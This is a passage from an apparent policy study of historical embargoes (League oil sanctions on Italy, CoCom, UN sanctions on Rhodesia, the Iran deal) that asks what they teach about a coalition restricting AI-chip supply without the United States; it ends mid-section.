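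The same distinction applies to AI hardware. Suppose a group of states withheld chip-making inputs from a third country, and the United States promised only to keep its own sales at their usual level. The target would lose most of its supply of high-bandwidth memory, because the American share is small, but little of its supply of finished AI chips, because the American share is large. The pledge would not help if the United States were the target.

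By the time the experts met, American sales to Italy were already far above normal. The British government gave Parliament the following figures for crude oil and liquid petroleum products, as recorded in Hansard.

| American exports, in barrels | To Italy, 1934 | To Italy, 1935 | To Italian Africa, 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 54,471 | 249,944 | 15,143 |
| September | 102,442 | 169,236 | 48 |
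| October | 21,486 | 501,776 | 25,777 |
| November | 94,018 | 596,772 | 111,246 |
| December | 75,674 | 990,485 | 69,429 |
| Total | 348,091 | 2,508,213 | 221,643 |

Exports to Italy in these five months were seven times as high as a year earlier. Exports to Italian Africa rose from 44 barrels in the same months of 1934 to more than 220,000. At roughly seven barrels to the tonne, the December shipments came to about 150,000 tonnes, or half of Italy's monthly consumption. League suppliers had not yet withheld any oil. Some of the increase must have supplied the war and some went into storage, so the figures cannot show how much further American companies would have expanded under an embargo. Italy's trade minister, Felice Guarneri, later wrote that all the large oil companies operating in the country had promised to keep supplying it even if the League banned the trade.

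President Roosevelt wanted to limit these sales but had no legal power to do so, because the Neutrality Act of August 1935 covered arms and did not mention oil. In January 1936 he told Congress that the United States was discouraging exports of war materials above peacetime levels, and his government proposed a new neutrality bill. In mid-February, as the experts' report came out, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee chose instead to extend the old act to May 1937. *League's Problem*, a press report from that week archived on Papers Past, concluded that there was now very little chance of holding American exports to the 1934 level. The extension became law on 29 February, according to a chronology on ibiblio, an online library. That day Roosevelt urged exporters to keep their trade with Italy and Ethiopia at a peacetime level, but they had no legal obligation to comply.

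Even a firm pledge would have needed a definition of "normal", and Ristuccia's working paper shows how much could have depended on it. He estimated Italy's demand for crude oil from monthly data on production, wages and prices, then projected it over the months of sanctions. If "normal" meant the average monthly American delivery since 1930, Italy would have received about 2,000 tonnes a month, and industrial production would have fallen by 80 per cent from March 1936. If it meant the highest single month, August 1934, Italy would have received about 11,400 tonnes a month, and production would have fallen by 28 per cent. The government could have avoided nearly all of that smaller fall by making oil more expensive relative to labour.

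The percentages are not very reliable, because the model's estimate of Italian demand jumps from 8,400 tonnes in April to more than 31,000 in May and then falls to zero in June, which would not happen in a working economy. A more reliable finding is that the highest month was more than five times the average, so a state could have kept to the wording of a pledge while defeating its purpose. To be usable, a pledge would have had to specify a quantity for each product and a period over which to measure it.

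### Fear of war with Italy

Britain and France might have refused to impose an oil embargo whatever the United States did. Brandon University reports that British leaders wanted above all to avoid a war with Italy, and had accepted sanctions partly because they would have lost the autumn election otherwise. France wanted to keep its informal military alliance with Italy, which both governments valued as a counterweight to Nazi Germany. According to TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*, Hugh Wilson, an American diplomat in Geneva, recalled hearing repeatedly that sanctions must not drive Italy to desperation.

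In December 1935 the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, drew up a plan to end the war by giving Italy a large part of Ethiopia. The plan leaked, the British public was outraged, and Hoare resigned. The British and French governments had been ready to reward the invasion, so they are unlikely to have been eager to cripple Italy with an oil embargo.

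The Suez Canal is a better test, because Britain could have closed it to Italian ships without American help. Italy sent its troops and supplies to East Africa through the canal. Ristuccia cites a historian's account that the British Admiralty expected closure alone to defeat Italy, but that ministers ruled it out because it risked war. American oil therefore cannot explain why the coalition left the canal open.

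Britain also looks less than sincere in its handling of the experts' report. Early in February, a member of the British delegation told the American consul, Gilbert, in confidence what the report would probably contain. Gilbert got the impression that no embargo would follow. His informant even suggested that the League might set a distant date for an embargo, then drop it as ineffective when the date arrived. According to a telegram in the US State Department archives, the experts' Mexican chairman was furious. He said that Britain had urged him to campaign for an embargo and had proposed him as chairman, but that its delegates were now calling the idea impracticable.

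But fear of war only partly explains why the League did not embargo oil. The committee left out oil under the same rule as copper and steel, and delegates from Chile and Belgium, which had no Mediterranean fleet to lose, raised the same worry about outside suppliers. The British government was also divided. On 2 March its new foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the League that Britain favoured an oil embargo, but according to Ristuccia, fierce opposition in both the British and French cabinets blocked the proposal. On 7 March German troops marched into the Rhineland, which the peace treaties had barred them from entering, and this gave France a new reason to keep Italy on its side.

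Either fear of war with Italy or the availability of American supplies might have been enough to prevent an embargo, and each made the other harder to overcome. A government has much less reason to risk war for a measure that outsiders can undo than for one that is likely to succeed. American supplies lowered the embargo's chance of success and gave ministers who feared Italy a respectable reason for doing nothing.

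Some newspapers argued at the time that the League should act first. The Spectator's *The Oil Sanctions Report* called this the best way to win American cooperation, since Americans could hardly be expected to restrict a trade that League members were continuing despite their duty to stop it. The *Manchester Guardian*'s correspondent quoted an opinion that Washington might restrain its exporters for fear of permanently losing customers to Romania and Russia. Ristuccia also believes Britain and France could have persuaded the United States, but he calls this a personal opinion. The vote in the Senate committee suggests persuasion would have been difficult.

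### An embargo that never happened

The League never banned oil sales to Italy, though some later accounts assume it did. Ristuccia points out that the economic historian Kindleberger, for example, wrote that small American companies broke a League oil embargo. The effects of such an embargo can therefore only be estimated, and the estimates depend heavily on when it would have begun and what it would have covered.

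By the time the experts reported, it was probably too late for an embargo to affect the fighting. Even with every exporter taking part, an embargo that began in mid-February would have reached full effect in the second half of May, and Addis Ababa fell on 5 May. If the embargo had begun with the other sanctions on 18 November, and stocks had been about the same, the shortage would have arrived around the beginning of March, two months before the city fell.

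An oil embargo would have affected Italian factories and civilian transport before it affected the army. The experts estimated that the war in Ethiopia consumed 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month. If Italy had reserved its entire stock of 750,000 tonnes for its forces there, it would have lasted at least two years. The army's supply was less secure than this suggests, because much of the stock was presumably fuel oil, which lorries and aircraft could not use, and because the navy and supply ships also needed oil. Even so, Ristuccia concludes that Italy already had enough men, equipment and fuel to win unless Britain closed the Suez Canal. According to the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini told Hitler in 1938 that an embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia "within a week". This cannot have been literally true, because Italy had three months of oil in storage.

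Ristuccia changed his conclusion about the wider economy. The working paper, which covered only coal and crude oil, concluded that an embargo by the League alone would have failed. *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (Ristuccia 2000), the published version, added fuel oil and the heavy residues that refineries process further, and found that a League embargo could have succeeded if the United States had merely kept its exports of each product at peacetime levels. The change makes sense because crude was only a small part of the oil Italy bought, with recorded imports of about 220,000 tonnes in 1935. His revised conclusion is also close to that of the League's experts.

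Both conclusions depend on the pledge that Congress declined to put into law. Without it, an embargo would probably have raised prices, which the expectation of an embargo had already helped to do. An Italian index of wholesale oil prices rose by about 40 per cent between June and November 1935, though new taxes on oil contributed. An embargo that began in November with the pledge in place could have seriously damaged Italian industry by the spring. Trade figures cannot show whether that damage would have made Mussolini abandon a war he was winning.

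## Western controls on technology sales to communist states, 1949–1994

The League's experts had to plan an oil embargo around a producer that would not join. After the Second World War, the United States organised its own embargo, and its allies joined. From 1950 to 1994 they worked through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union, its allies and China. Because the United States, the dominant partner, was a member, CoCom's history gives some idea of what a coalition would lose without such a partner.

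### Lists, exceptions and no treaty

CoCom met in Paris. Its first seven members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy and the Benelux countries. West Germany, Canada, Japan and others had joined by 1953. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), a study for the US Congress, describes three lists of controlled goods. Two covered weapons and nuclear materials, and members seldom argued about them. The third covered industrial goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers, jet engines and machine tools. Members embargoed some of these goods, limited the quantity of others, and sold the rest on condition that the seller monitored their use.

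A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request an exception. The committee considered requests every week, and a single objection was enough to block one. Changes to the lists also needed unanimity, so any member could stop the others from adding or removing an item.

CoCom had no legal force. It rested on a "gentlemen's agreement", which members may never have written down, and it could not punish anyone. Only national courts could penalise a company that broke the rules. CoCom's secrecy helped governments that would have struggled to defend the embargo at home, such as Italy's, where the Communist Party won nearly a third of the vote. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it.

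Members could override a refusal by claiming a national interest, but a State Department official counted only about a dozen such cases in 30 years. This figure makes CoCom look more effective than it was, because governments more often avoided submitting awkward sales to the committee.

### What Washington supplied

In CoCom's early years, the United States could impose a high financial cost on countries that refused to cooperate. Under the Battle Act of 1951, a country that exported restricted goods to communist states could lose its American aid. In 1949, American aid to Western Europe was worth more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe.

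| Year | US aid to Western Europe ($ billion) | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe ($ billion) | Items on CoCom's embargo list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 86 (November) |
| 1951 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 270 (November) |
| 1952 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 285 (January) |
| 1954 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 170 (August) |
| 1955 | 2.0 | 2.5 | no figure |

These figures, from the Office of Technology Assessment, are not evidence that aid determined how strict the embargo was. The Korean War, which began in 1950, caused the list to more than triple even as aid fell by over half. Members cut the list by a third in 1954, after the war, although aid was still worth more than the trade. By 1955 about three quarters of the aid was military, and withdrawing it would have weakened the defences that the embargo existed to protect.

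No president ever cut off aid under the Battle Act. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether this was because the threat worked or because Washington wanted to avoid a quarrel. American officials agreed to some exceptions to give the president grounds for continuing an ally's aid.

Control over technology gave the United States longer-lasting influence. It claimed authority over American goods even after a foreign company had bought them, so a French company needed an American licence to resell them to the Soviet Union. This mattered most for computers, which made up well over half the value of approved exceptions in 1977 and often came only from American companies. But this control was incomplete. In 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision the following year, but a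 French company got the contract.

Washington could also threaten to cut off supplies unrelated to the sale. In 1975 the United States and Britain objected in CoCom to a West German plan to build a nuclear power station in Kaliningrad. West Germany bought enriched uranium from the United States and feared losing it. It abandoned the project in 1976, but the official reason was a disagreement with the Soviet Union over electricity for West Berlin, so the effect of American pressure is uncertain.

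American intelligence agencies tracked what Soviet buyers obtained despite the embargo. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that by the early 1980s about a thousand agents of the KGB, the Soviet security service, were trying to steal foreign technology. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had acquired about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

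The most distinctive American contribution to CoCom may have been a willingness to refuse sales. In 1977 CoCom turned down only 31 of 1,087 requests for exceptions, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. Other members may have had doubts about the same sales and kept quiet because they expected the Americans to object, but it is hard to see who else would have refused them. The United States also sought more exceptions than any other member, and received 500 of the 1,035 approved in 1978. Its slow reviews delayed other countries' requests, and some allies suspected it of protecting American companies from competition.

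### Britain and the stricter list for China

During the Korean War, a parallel committee, ChinCom, embargoed more goods for China than CoCom did for the Soviet Union. The gap, called the China differential, widened in 1954, when members shortened the Soviet list. Britain thought it farcical that companies could sell goods to Moscow that they could not sell to Beijing.

Washington could stop the other members from shortening the list of goods embargoed for China, but they increasingly used exceptions to bypass it. *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* (Kalijarvi, 1957) reports that governments had proposed shipping $3 million of embargoed goods to China in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. Kalijarvi warned that the dispute could divide the United States from Britain and France, and recommended a compromise to save the rest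 of the controls.

An American memorandum, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, had warned in 1955 that Washington would find it "almost impossible" to prevent a relaxation of the controls without a special effort to win over its allies. In January 1956 Britain proposed freeing a first group of goods over six months and ending the whole differential within a year, according to *Summary Report and Recommendations*, an American government report. A year later Washington was still asking its allies to tighten the controls.

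ChinCom's members negotiated for three weeks in May 1957. The Press' *Trade with China* (1957), a newspaper report published during the talks, quoted a correspondent who expected the other 13 members to hold out alongside Britain. On 30 May the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that Britain would in future use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc. He said that the others had apparently waited for Britain's decision and that he expected most of them to follow it (Hansard, 1957). CoCom's members abolished the differential that year. President Eisenhower told reporters in June that he saw little advantage in the United States keeping the differential, according to an editor's note to Macmillan's *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* (1957).

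Britain abandoned only the stricter list for China, which it thought pointless. It still refused to sell China anything on the Soviet list, while the United States kept its own much wider ban. American opposition had kept the stricter list in place for about three years after most allies lost patience with it, but could not hold them to it indefinitely.

The extra restrictions probably had a modest effect on China. *Summary Report and Recommendations* noted that China could not export much more than it already did, which limited what it could afford to buy. British trade with China remained small after the extra restrictions ended.

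### The Soviet gas pipeline

The United States had tried to obstruct a Soviet pipeline once before, in November 1962, when it sought to stop exports of the large steel pipes that the Soviet Union needed to carry oil to Eastern Europe. It put the embargo through NATO because it knew that Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany, which depended most on American support, made its companies cancel contracts they had already signed. Britain ignored the embargo, and Italy and Japan also kept selling. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the pipeline was only a year late and the Soviet Union had expanded its own pipe production in response.

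Twenty years later the dispute was over a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union. In 1982 it extended them to European companies making pipeline equipment with American technology. It acted under American law, not under a CoCom decision.

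European governments told their companies to ignore the orders and honour their Soviet contracts. The French foreign minister accused the United States of declaring economic warfare on its allies. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of President Reagan, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The British also resented that the United States was still selling wheat to the Soviet Union. Lind and Mastanduno cite Antony Blinken, later US secretary of state, who found in a history of the dispute that the embargo left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected". Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in November 1982.

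The episode is mildly encouraging for states that may want to act on AI without the United States. European governments defied an explicit American order at a tense point in the Cold War, even though they relied on the United States for their defence. But they were protecting sales that their companies wanted to make, whereas a coalition that withheld chip-making equipment would be asking companies to give up sales. If the American government opposed the restriction, those companies would side with it.

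### Machine tools for a Soviet shipyard

In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced computer-controlled milling machines, in breach of CoCom's rules. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, which used them to make quieter submarine propellers. In 1987 American analysts noticed that the propellers were better than any the Soviet Union had made before, and an American investigation traced the machines to their suppliers.

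Toshiba had at first turned the Soviet buyers down. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling them similar equipment. The French government excused those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the permitted limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". Toshiba's sale was a worse breach than the French sales.

CoCom could not punish the companies. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred their parent companies from American government contracts for the same period. The threat of losing the American market gave other companies a strong reason to obey the rules, but the Soviet shipyard already had its machines. Japan and Norway could have refused export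 licences or punished the sales without American help. The United States added the intelligence that exposed the sale, the anger to pursue it, and a large market to withhold.

### When the allies complied

The political scientist Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* examines how CoCom's members cooperated effectively. He and Lind later wrote that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when Washington generally accepted its allies' wish for a short list of controlled goods and negotiated with them over enforcement. Discipline weakened in the 1970s, as relations with Moscow improved and the United States sought more exceptions for its own companies. The American company Bryant Grinder got permission to sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance. Other members followed the American example. The value of approved exceptions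 rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

On this account, allies complied when the rules covered goods with a clear military use and the United States followed them too. They resisted when the United States tried to weaken the whole Soviet economy or punish Moscow for its conduct. *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (Mastanduno 1990) traces the disputes to differences over how much members gained from the trade, whether controls were useful, and how trade affected security.

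This explains the China and pipeline disputes better than American aid does. CoCom lasted almost four decades after the Battle Act stopped giving the United States leverage, and members had already shortened the list before then. But the allies also depended on the United States for security. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* attributes American influence over the controls partly to the allies' trust in American security guarantees, which lasted throughout. West Germany's compliance in 1962 also suggests that persuasion worked better on a government too dependent on the United States to refuse.

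Allies' compliance is a poor measure of American influence if they would have adopted most of the rules anyway. Officials in West Germany, France and Japan told the Office of Technology Assessment that they would ban military exports even without CoCom. Without it, they expected some weapons technology to leak and European governments to relax controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. If they were right, American participation mattered most for controls on these dual-use goods. The Office of Technology Assessment called its interviews impressionistic, and the officials had some reason to play down their need for American supervision.

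Analysts disagree about how much the Soviet Union lost by being refused such goods. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that the controls contributed to an American lead in electronics of two to five years. Philip Hanson, an economist with no stake in the controls, concluded that the embargo "probably" delayed Soviet military development. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet purchases and theft had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s.

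The Soviet Union also made poor use of the Western technology it got. Factory managers had little reason to risk missing their production quotas by trying new methods. Lind and Mastanduno repeat Hanson's story of managers who made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands, three turns and the direction. The Soviet economy therefore caused some of the delay that officials credited to CoCom.

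### What other members could have replaced

Other governments could have maintained the lists, held the meetings and gathered some of the intelligence without the United States. French intelligence, for example, recruited an engineer inside the KGB's technology directorate and passed his "Farewell" documents to Washington. The Pentagon based its estimate of Soviet gains on these documents. West German and French officials also thought that companies policed the embargo to some extent, because each watched for illegal sales by its competitors.

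Without the United States, controls on computers would have been much harder to maintain than controls on machine tools. If American companies had sold computers freely to Moscow, a European refusal would have achieved as little as a League of Nations oil embargo on Italy. Japan and several European countries made advanced machine tools, so together they might have kept the best ones from the Soviet Union without American participation. They would still have needed to deal with neutral suppliers such as Sweden and Switzerland, with which Washington negotiated separate arrangements.

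The suppliers would also have needed a member willing to object when another wanted to make a profitable sale, and in 1977 the objector was almost always the United States. A coalition that withheld lithography machines or memory would start with a stronger technical position than CoCom's European members had in computers. But one of its own members would have to be willing to object, and the others would have to accept refusals from a country that did not guarantee their security.

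The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and CoCom's members disbanded the committee on 31 March 1994. The United States was still a member and still had its technology, its market and its military alliances, but the members no longer agreed on a target. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment had expected Western Europe to support an embargo on military technology for as long as it saw the Soviet Union as a threat. Once that threat had gone, a committee with no treaty and a unanimity rule could not hold governments to restrictions they no longer saw a reason to accept. Its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, names no target, includes Russia and lets each government decide what to export.

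## United Nations sanctions on Rhodesia after the United States resumed imports

The sanctions the United Nations imposed on Rhodesia in 1966 bound every member under the UN Charter, whereas CoCom was not based on a treaty. The United States voted for the sanctions but openly broke them from 1972 to 1977, buying Rhodesian chrome under a law Congress had passed for that purpose. The other members kept the sanctions in force during those years.

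Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a self-governing British colony. Its white minority, less than 5 per cent of the population, controlled the government. Britain would not grant independence without guaranteed progress towards majority rule, so in November 1965 the government of Ian Smith declared independence unilaterally. Britain ruled out military force and went to the UN Security Council, which first asked members for a voluntary oil embargo. In December 1966, Resolution 232 banned members from buying Rhodesia's main exports, including chrome, asbestos, tobacco and copper, and from selling it oil, arms, aircraft or motor vehicles. Resolution 253 of May 1968 extended the ban to nearly all trade and investment, with exceptions for medicine, education, news and humanitarian supplies.

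A UN committee collected allegations of violations and passed them to the governments concerned, but it could not punish anyone. *Implementation of Economic Sanctions Against Rhodesia* (Staats, 1977), a report by the US Congress's auditor, explained that enforcement depended on each member's willingness to police its own companies.

### A law that did not mention Rhodesia

Steelmakers need chromium for stainless and other hard steels, and the United States depended on imports of chromite, the ore of chromium. Michel's *The Luster of Chrome* reports that Rhodesia supplied between a quarter and a third of those imports before the sanctions. Afterwards the Soviet Union became the main alternative. Opponents of the sanctions argued that, to punish an anti-communist government, the United States was relying on its chief enemy for a metal used in weapons.

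Two American companies with Rhodesian mines, Union Carbide and Foote Mineral, wanted to resume importing ore. Union Carbide had paid for 150,000 tons in late 1966, sending the last million dollars to its South African subsidiary on the day the Security Council banned the trade. President Nixon let it import that ore in 1970 but refused Foote Mineral, which had mined its ore after the ban. In 1971, executives from both companies, and from the steelmakers Colt Industries and Allegheny Ludlum, urged Congress to lift the ban altogether.

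Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia sought to reopen imports of Rhodesian chrome through an amendment that did not name Rhodesia. From 1 January 1972, it barred the president from banning imports of any "strategic and critical" material from a non-communist country while imports of the same material from communist countries remained legal. The president could still have complied with both the amendment and the UN sanctions by banning Soviet chrome too. Secretary of State William Rogers proposed this, but other departments objected, and Nixon sided with them.

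The security argument for importing Rhodesian chrome was weaker than it sounded. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive-Legislative Consultation on Foreign Policy* (1982), the State Department told Congress that industry's inventories, other suppliers and the national stockpile could meet American needs. A Colt witness testified that "Soviet" ore had about the same titanium content as Rhodesian ore, which suggested that the Soviet Union was reselling Rhodesian chrome. He admitted that this evidence was circumstantial, and a US Geological Survey test suggested otherwise. Byrd had said that his amendment covered only chrome ore, but it also let companies import Rhodesian nickel and asbestos, which they could easily buy elsewhere.

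Foreign affairs committees in both houses had blocked similar bills, so Byrd attached his as an amendment to a military procurement bill. The State Department lobbied against the amendment, but Nixon privately told his adviser Henry Kissinger, "I am for the Byrd Amendment". Kissinger advised him to oppose it in public and let Congress take the blame. Nixon signed the bill in November 1971. The Treasury issued a general import licence in late January 1972, and the first cargo, 25,000 tons of chromite for Foote Mineral, reached Louisiana in March.

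The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Diggs v. Schultz Historic Case* records that a lawsuit on behalf of black members of Congress and Zimbabwean exiles failed to overturn the amendment. Several attempts at repeal also failed. By 1977, the steel industry needed Rhodesia less. E. F. Andrews of Allegheny Ludlum, who still opposed sanctions in principle, conceded that steelmakers had learned to use lower-grade ferrochrome, an alloy of iron and chromium, from other countries. Rhodesian ferrochrome was also taking business from American producers. President Carter, who took office that January, made repeal a priority and signed it on 18 March.

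The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-12* (1977) restored the ban and also barred foreign steel containing chromium unless the government of the country that made it certified that none of the chromium was Rhodesian. Only a UN member with a very large market could have put that kind of pressure on third countries.

### Where Rhodesia's exports went

Between January 1972 and October 1976, American companies reported importing about $150 million of Rhodesian materials, roughly 5 per cent of Rhodesia's exports in that period. Staats's breakdown for 1974, based on UN estimates, shows a smaller American share.

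| Destination or route, 1974 | $ million | Share of exports |
|---|---|---|
| South African customs union (South Africa and four neighbours) | about 250 | 42% |
| World markets through neighbouring countries, with the origin disguised | about 286 | 48% |
| Malawi and Zambia, recorded | 36 | 6% |
| United States, recorded | 19 | 3% |
| Switzerland and others, recorded | 8 | 1% |
| Total | about 600 | 100% |

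The UN committee inferred the disguised trade from discrepancies in trade statistics. In 1974, for example, importing countries reported 196,000 tons more asbestos from the South African customs union than the union seemed to have exported. The union's own exports matched its production, so the extra asbestos probably came from Rhodesia.

By these estimates, the disguised trade was about 15 times as large as the recorded American purchases. The American figure is a minimum, because American companies may have bought disguised goods too. American tourists also spent at least $16.3 million a year in Rhodesia, according to the American Committee on Africa, a campaign group. The Treasury counted only the tourists it had licensed and put their spending at $600,000 or more.

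Far more Rhodesian asbestos evaded sanctions through South Africa than through Mozambique, which Portugal ruled until June 1975. The UN committee attributed about 226,000 tons of Rhodesia's 1974 asbestos exports to the South African customs union and 19,000 to Mozambique. It did not break down the other disguised goods this way, and Mozambique may have handled a larger share of those.

Most of the final buyers were in countries that claimed to be applying the sanctions. *'Honoured more in the breach than in the observance'*, a study of the international response, finds that most countries broke the sanctions or did little to enforce them, including some that had led the campaign for them. South Africa never promised to apply the sanctions, which Michel overlooks in calling the United States the only nation formally defying them when Nixon left office in 1974.

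Gaps in the sanctions helped some Rhodesian industries far more than others. Tobacco exports fell from 87,000 tons in 1965 to 21,000 in 1968, and did not exceed 40,000 in any year from then until 1974. Asbestos exports dipped at first, but by 1974 they were almost double their 1965 level. The countries that reported their trade sold Rhodesia $36 million of oil, vehicles and aircraft in 1965 and only $130,000 in 1974. But the UN heard of no petrol shortage and concluded that oil was arriving through neighbouring countries.

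Some of that oil may have come from companies whose home governments supported the sanctions. Church investigators accused a large American oil company of supplying Rhodesia through its South African subsidiary. The parent company replied that South African law barred the subsidiary from disclosing its sales and might require it to sell to any willing buyer. The Treasury said it had no authority over a subsidiary incorporated abroad.

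In March 1970 African states proposed closing the South African and Portuguese routes by extending the sanctions to both countries, but Britain and the United States vetoed the Security Council resolution. American companies had about a billion dollars invested in the region's white-ruled states, most notably South Africa, and President Johnson's administration had already rejected wider sanctions for fear of harming Western interests and provoking a military confrontation. The veto probably did more than the Byrd Amendment to keep Rhodesia trading, because it protected routes that carried most of the country's exports.

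The United States was the strongest member of the coalition, but South Africa mattered more to Rhodesian trade. A leading state's breach does so little damage only when its share is small. The United States has a small share of high-bandwidth memory, but not of training compute. If a coalition withheld this memory from a third country, more of it might arrive through transit states than through American sales.

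### Whether other governments followed

In 1970 the State Department feared that the Union Carbide exemption would lead to accusations that the United States had caused the sanctions to collapse. The much larger breach of 1972 did not end the sanctions. The UN committee repeatedly condemned the American imports as a "flagrant violation", and in April 1976 the Security Council extended the sanctions to insurance, trade names and franchises. Senator Gale McGee, who led attempts to repeal the law allowing the imports, approvingly quoted a commentator's phrase, "chrome-plated treaty violation", in *The U.S. Congress and the Rhodesian Chrome Issue* (1972).

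It is uncertain whether other governments used the American breach as an excuse to relax their own controls. Staats mentions none that did, but a government that let its companies buy Rhodesian goods in secret had no reason to explain itself in public.

The trade figures are also inconclusive. If the American example had loosened controls everywhere, disguised exports of every good should have risen from 1972. Asbestos exports fell that year and then more than doubled by 1974, while tobacco exports rose until 1973 and then halved. The disguised trade in both goods was already well established by the late 1960s. The United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* describes a 1967 UN seminar at which speakers blamed the weakness of the sanctions on support for Rhodesia from Portugal, South Africa, Britain and the United States, and on growing trade with other Western countries.

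The evidence is stronger that American officials used other governments' lax enforcement as an excuse. The Treasury told a member of Congress that it would not enforce the sanctions more strictly than other UN members did, because that would be unfair to American business. When critics wanted to close Rhodesia's information office in Washington for promoting trade, the State Department adopted Britain's narrow definition, under which "promotion" meant an actual sale. In 1975 Britain rejected a Swedish proposal to deny landing rights to flights that stopped in Rhodesia, arguing that the London flights belonged to South African Airways, so British airlines were not breaking the rule.

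The Byrd Amendment weakened enforcement inside the United States, because it is hard to prosecute one company for buying Rhodesian goods when another can do so legally. A Commerce Department official named the amendment as one of the obstacles to his office's work, along with too few staff and a lack of cooperation from allies.

### The settlement of 1979

Sanctions alone did not make Smith accept majority rule. British attempts to negotiate a settlement failed in 1966, 1968 and 1972. A 1969 American government study found no likelihood that black guerrillas would seriously threaten southern Africa's white governments in the foreseeable future. At about the same time, the CIA director reported that Rhodesia's economy was relatively prosperous and that isolation had strengthened white support for Smith.

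The war then changed his position. Guerrillas of the Zimbabwe African National Union (ZANU) began large-scale operations at the end of 1972 from parts of Mozambique that anti-Portuguese rebels had captured. Mozambique's independence in June 1975 strengthened them further, while a rival movement attacked from Zambia. The number of visitors to Rhodesia rose from 343,000 in 1965 to 405,000 in 1972, despite seven years of isolation, then fell to 288,000 in 1973. This is not an entirely fair comparison of war and sanctions, because the sanctions did not explicitly prohibit tourism, but it suggests how quickly the fighting affected the business.

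South Africa's influence is harder to measure, because trade figures show only how much pressure it could have applied. Its customs union took about 42 per cent of Rhodesia's exports in 1974, supplied about 45 per cent of its imports and handled much of the remaining trade. Rhodesia had no coast, and after Mozambique became independent, South Africa was the only friendly country between it and the sea. The South African government could therefore have threatened Smith with far greater economic damage than the UN ever caused.

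The sanctions seem to have had their greatest effect on the kind of settlement Smith had to accept. In March 1978 he agreed with three black leaders inside Rhodesia to hold elections, but the agreement excluded the guerrilla movements and protected white interests. The Congressional Research Service believes he expected some countries to lift the sanctions in return. Bishop Abel Muzorewa won the elections in April 1979 and became the country's first black prime minister, but the sanctions stayed in force and the war continued.

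The United States might easily have lifted the sanctions at that point. Many in Congress wanted to, and the Heritage Foundation's *Rhodesia and Case-Javits* describes a law that would have ended American enforcement after December 1978 if the president found that Rhodesia was willing to negotiate with all parties and had held free elections. Carter kept the sanctions. In Britain, observers expected Margaret Thatcher's new Conservative government to drop them and recognise Muzorewa, but Foreign Office officials, British businessmen with African interests and American officials apparently persuaded her that this would damage Britain's position in the world.

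Her government instead brought all sides to Lancaster House in London in September. They agreed on a new constitution, a ceasefire and a temporary British governor, and signed the agreement on 21 December. The Security Council lifted the sanctions the same day. ZANU's leader, Robert Mugabe, won the election in February 1980.

The war probably forced the negotiations, and the sanctions made it harder for Smith and Muzorewa to settle without the guerrillas. American compliance may have mattered more at this stage than it ever had for the chrome trade, because American officials would have been poorly placed to urge Thatcher to keep the sanctions if the United States had still been importing Rhodesian chrome in 1979.

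## The Iran nuclear deal after the United States left in 2018

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in exchange for trade. When the United States left the deal in May 2018, it threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran, which made it hard for the other parties to deliver the trade they had promised. By contrast, when the United States broke the sanctions on Rhodesia, it did not punish countries that kept applying them. The Iran deal therefore tests whether partners can keep a bargain when the departing state punishes their firms.

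Iran agreed the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It promised not to enrich uranium beyond 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power stations (a weapon usually needs about 90 per cent), and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked both limits. In January 2016 the other parties lifted their nuclear-related sanctions. *Updated Blocking Statute in support of Iran nuclear deal enters into force* (2018), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), called the resulting trade an essential part of the deal. After President Trump withdrew, the United States reimposed its sanctions in two stages, in August and November 2018.

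### One company's choice

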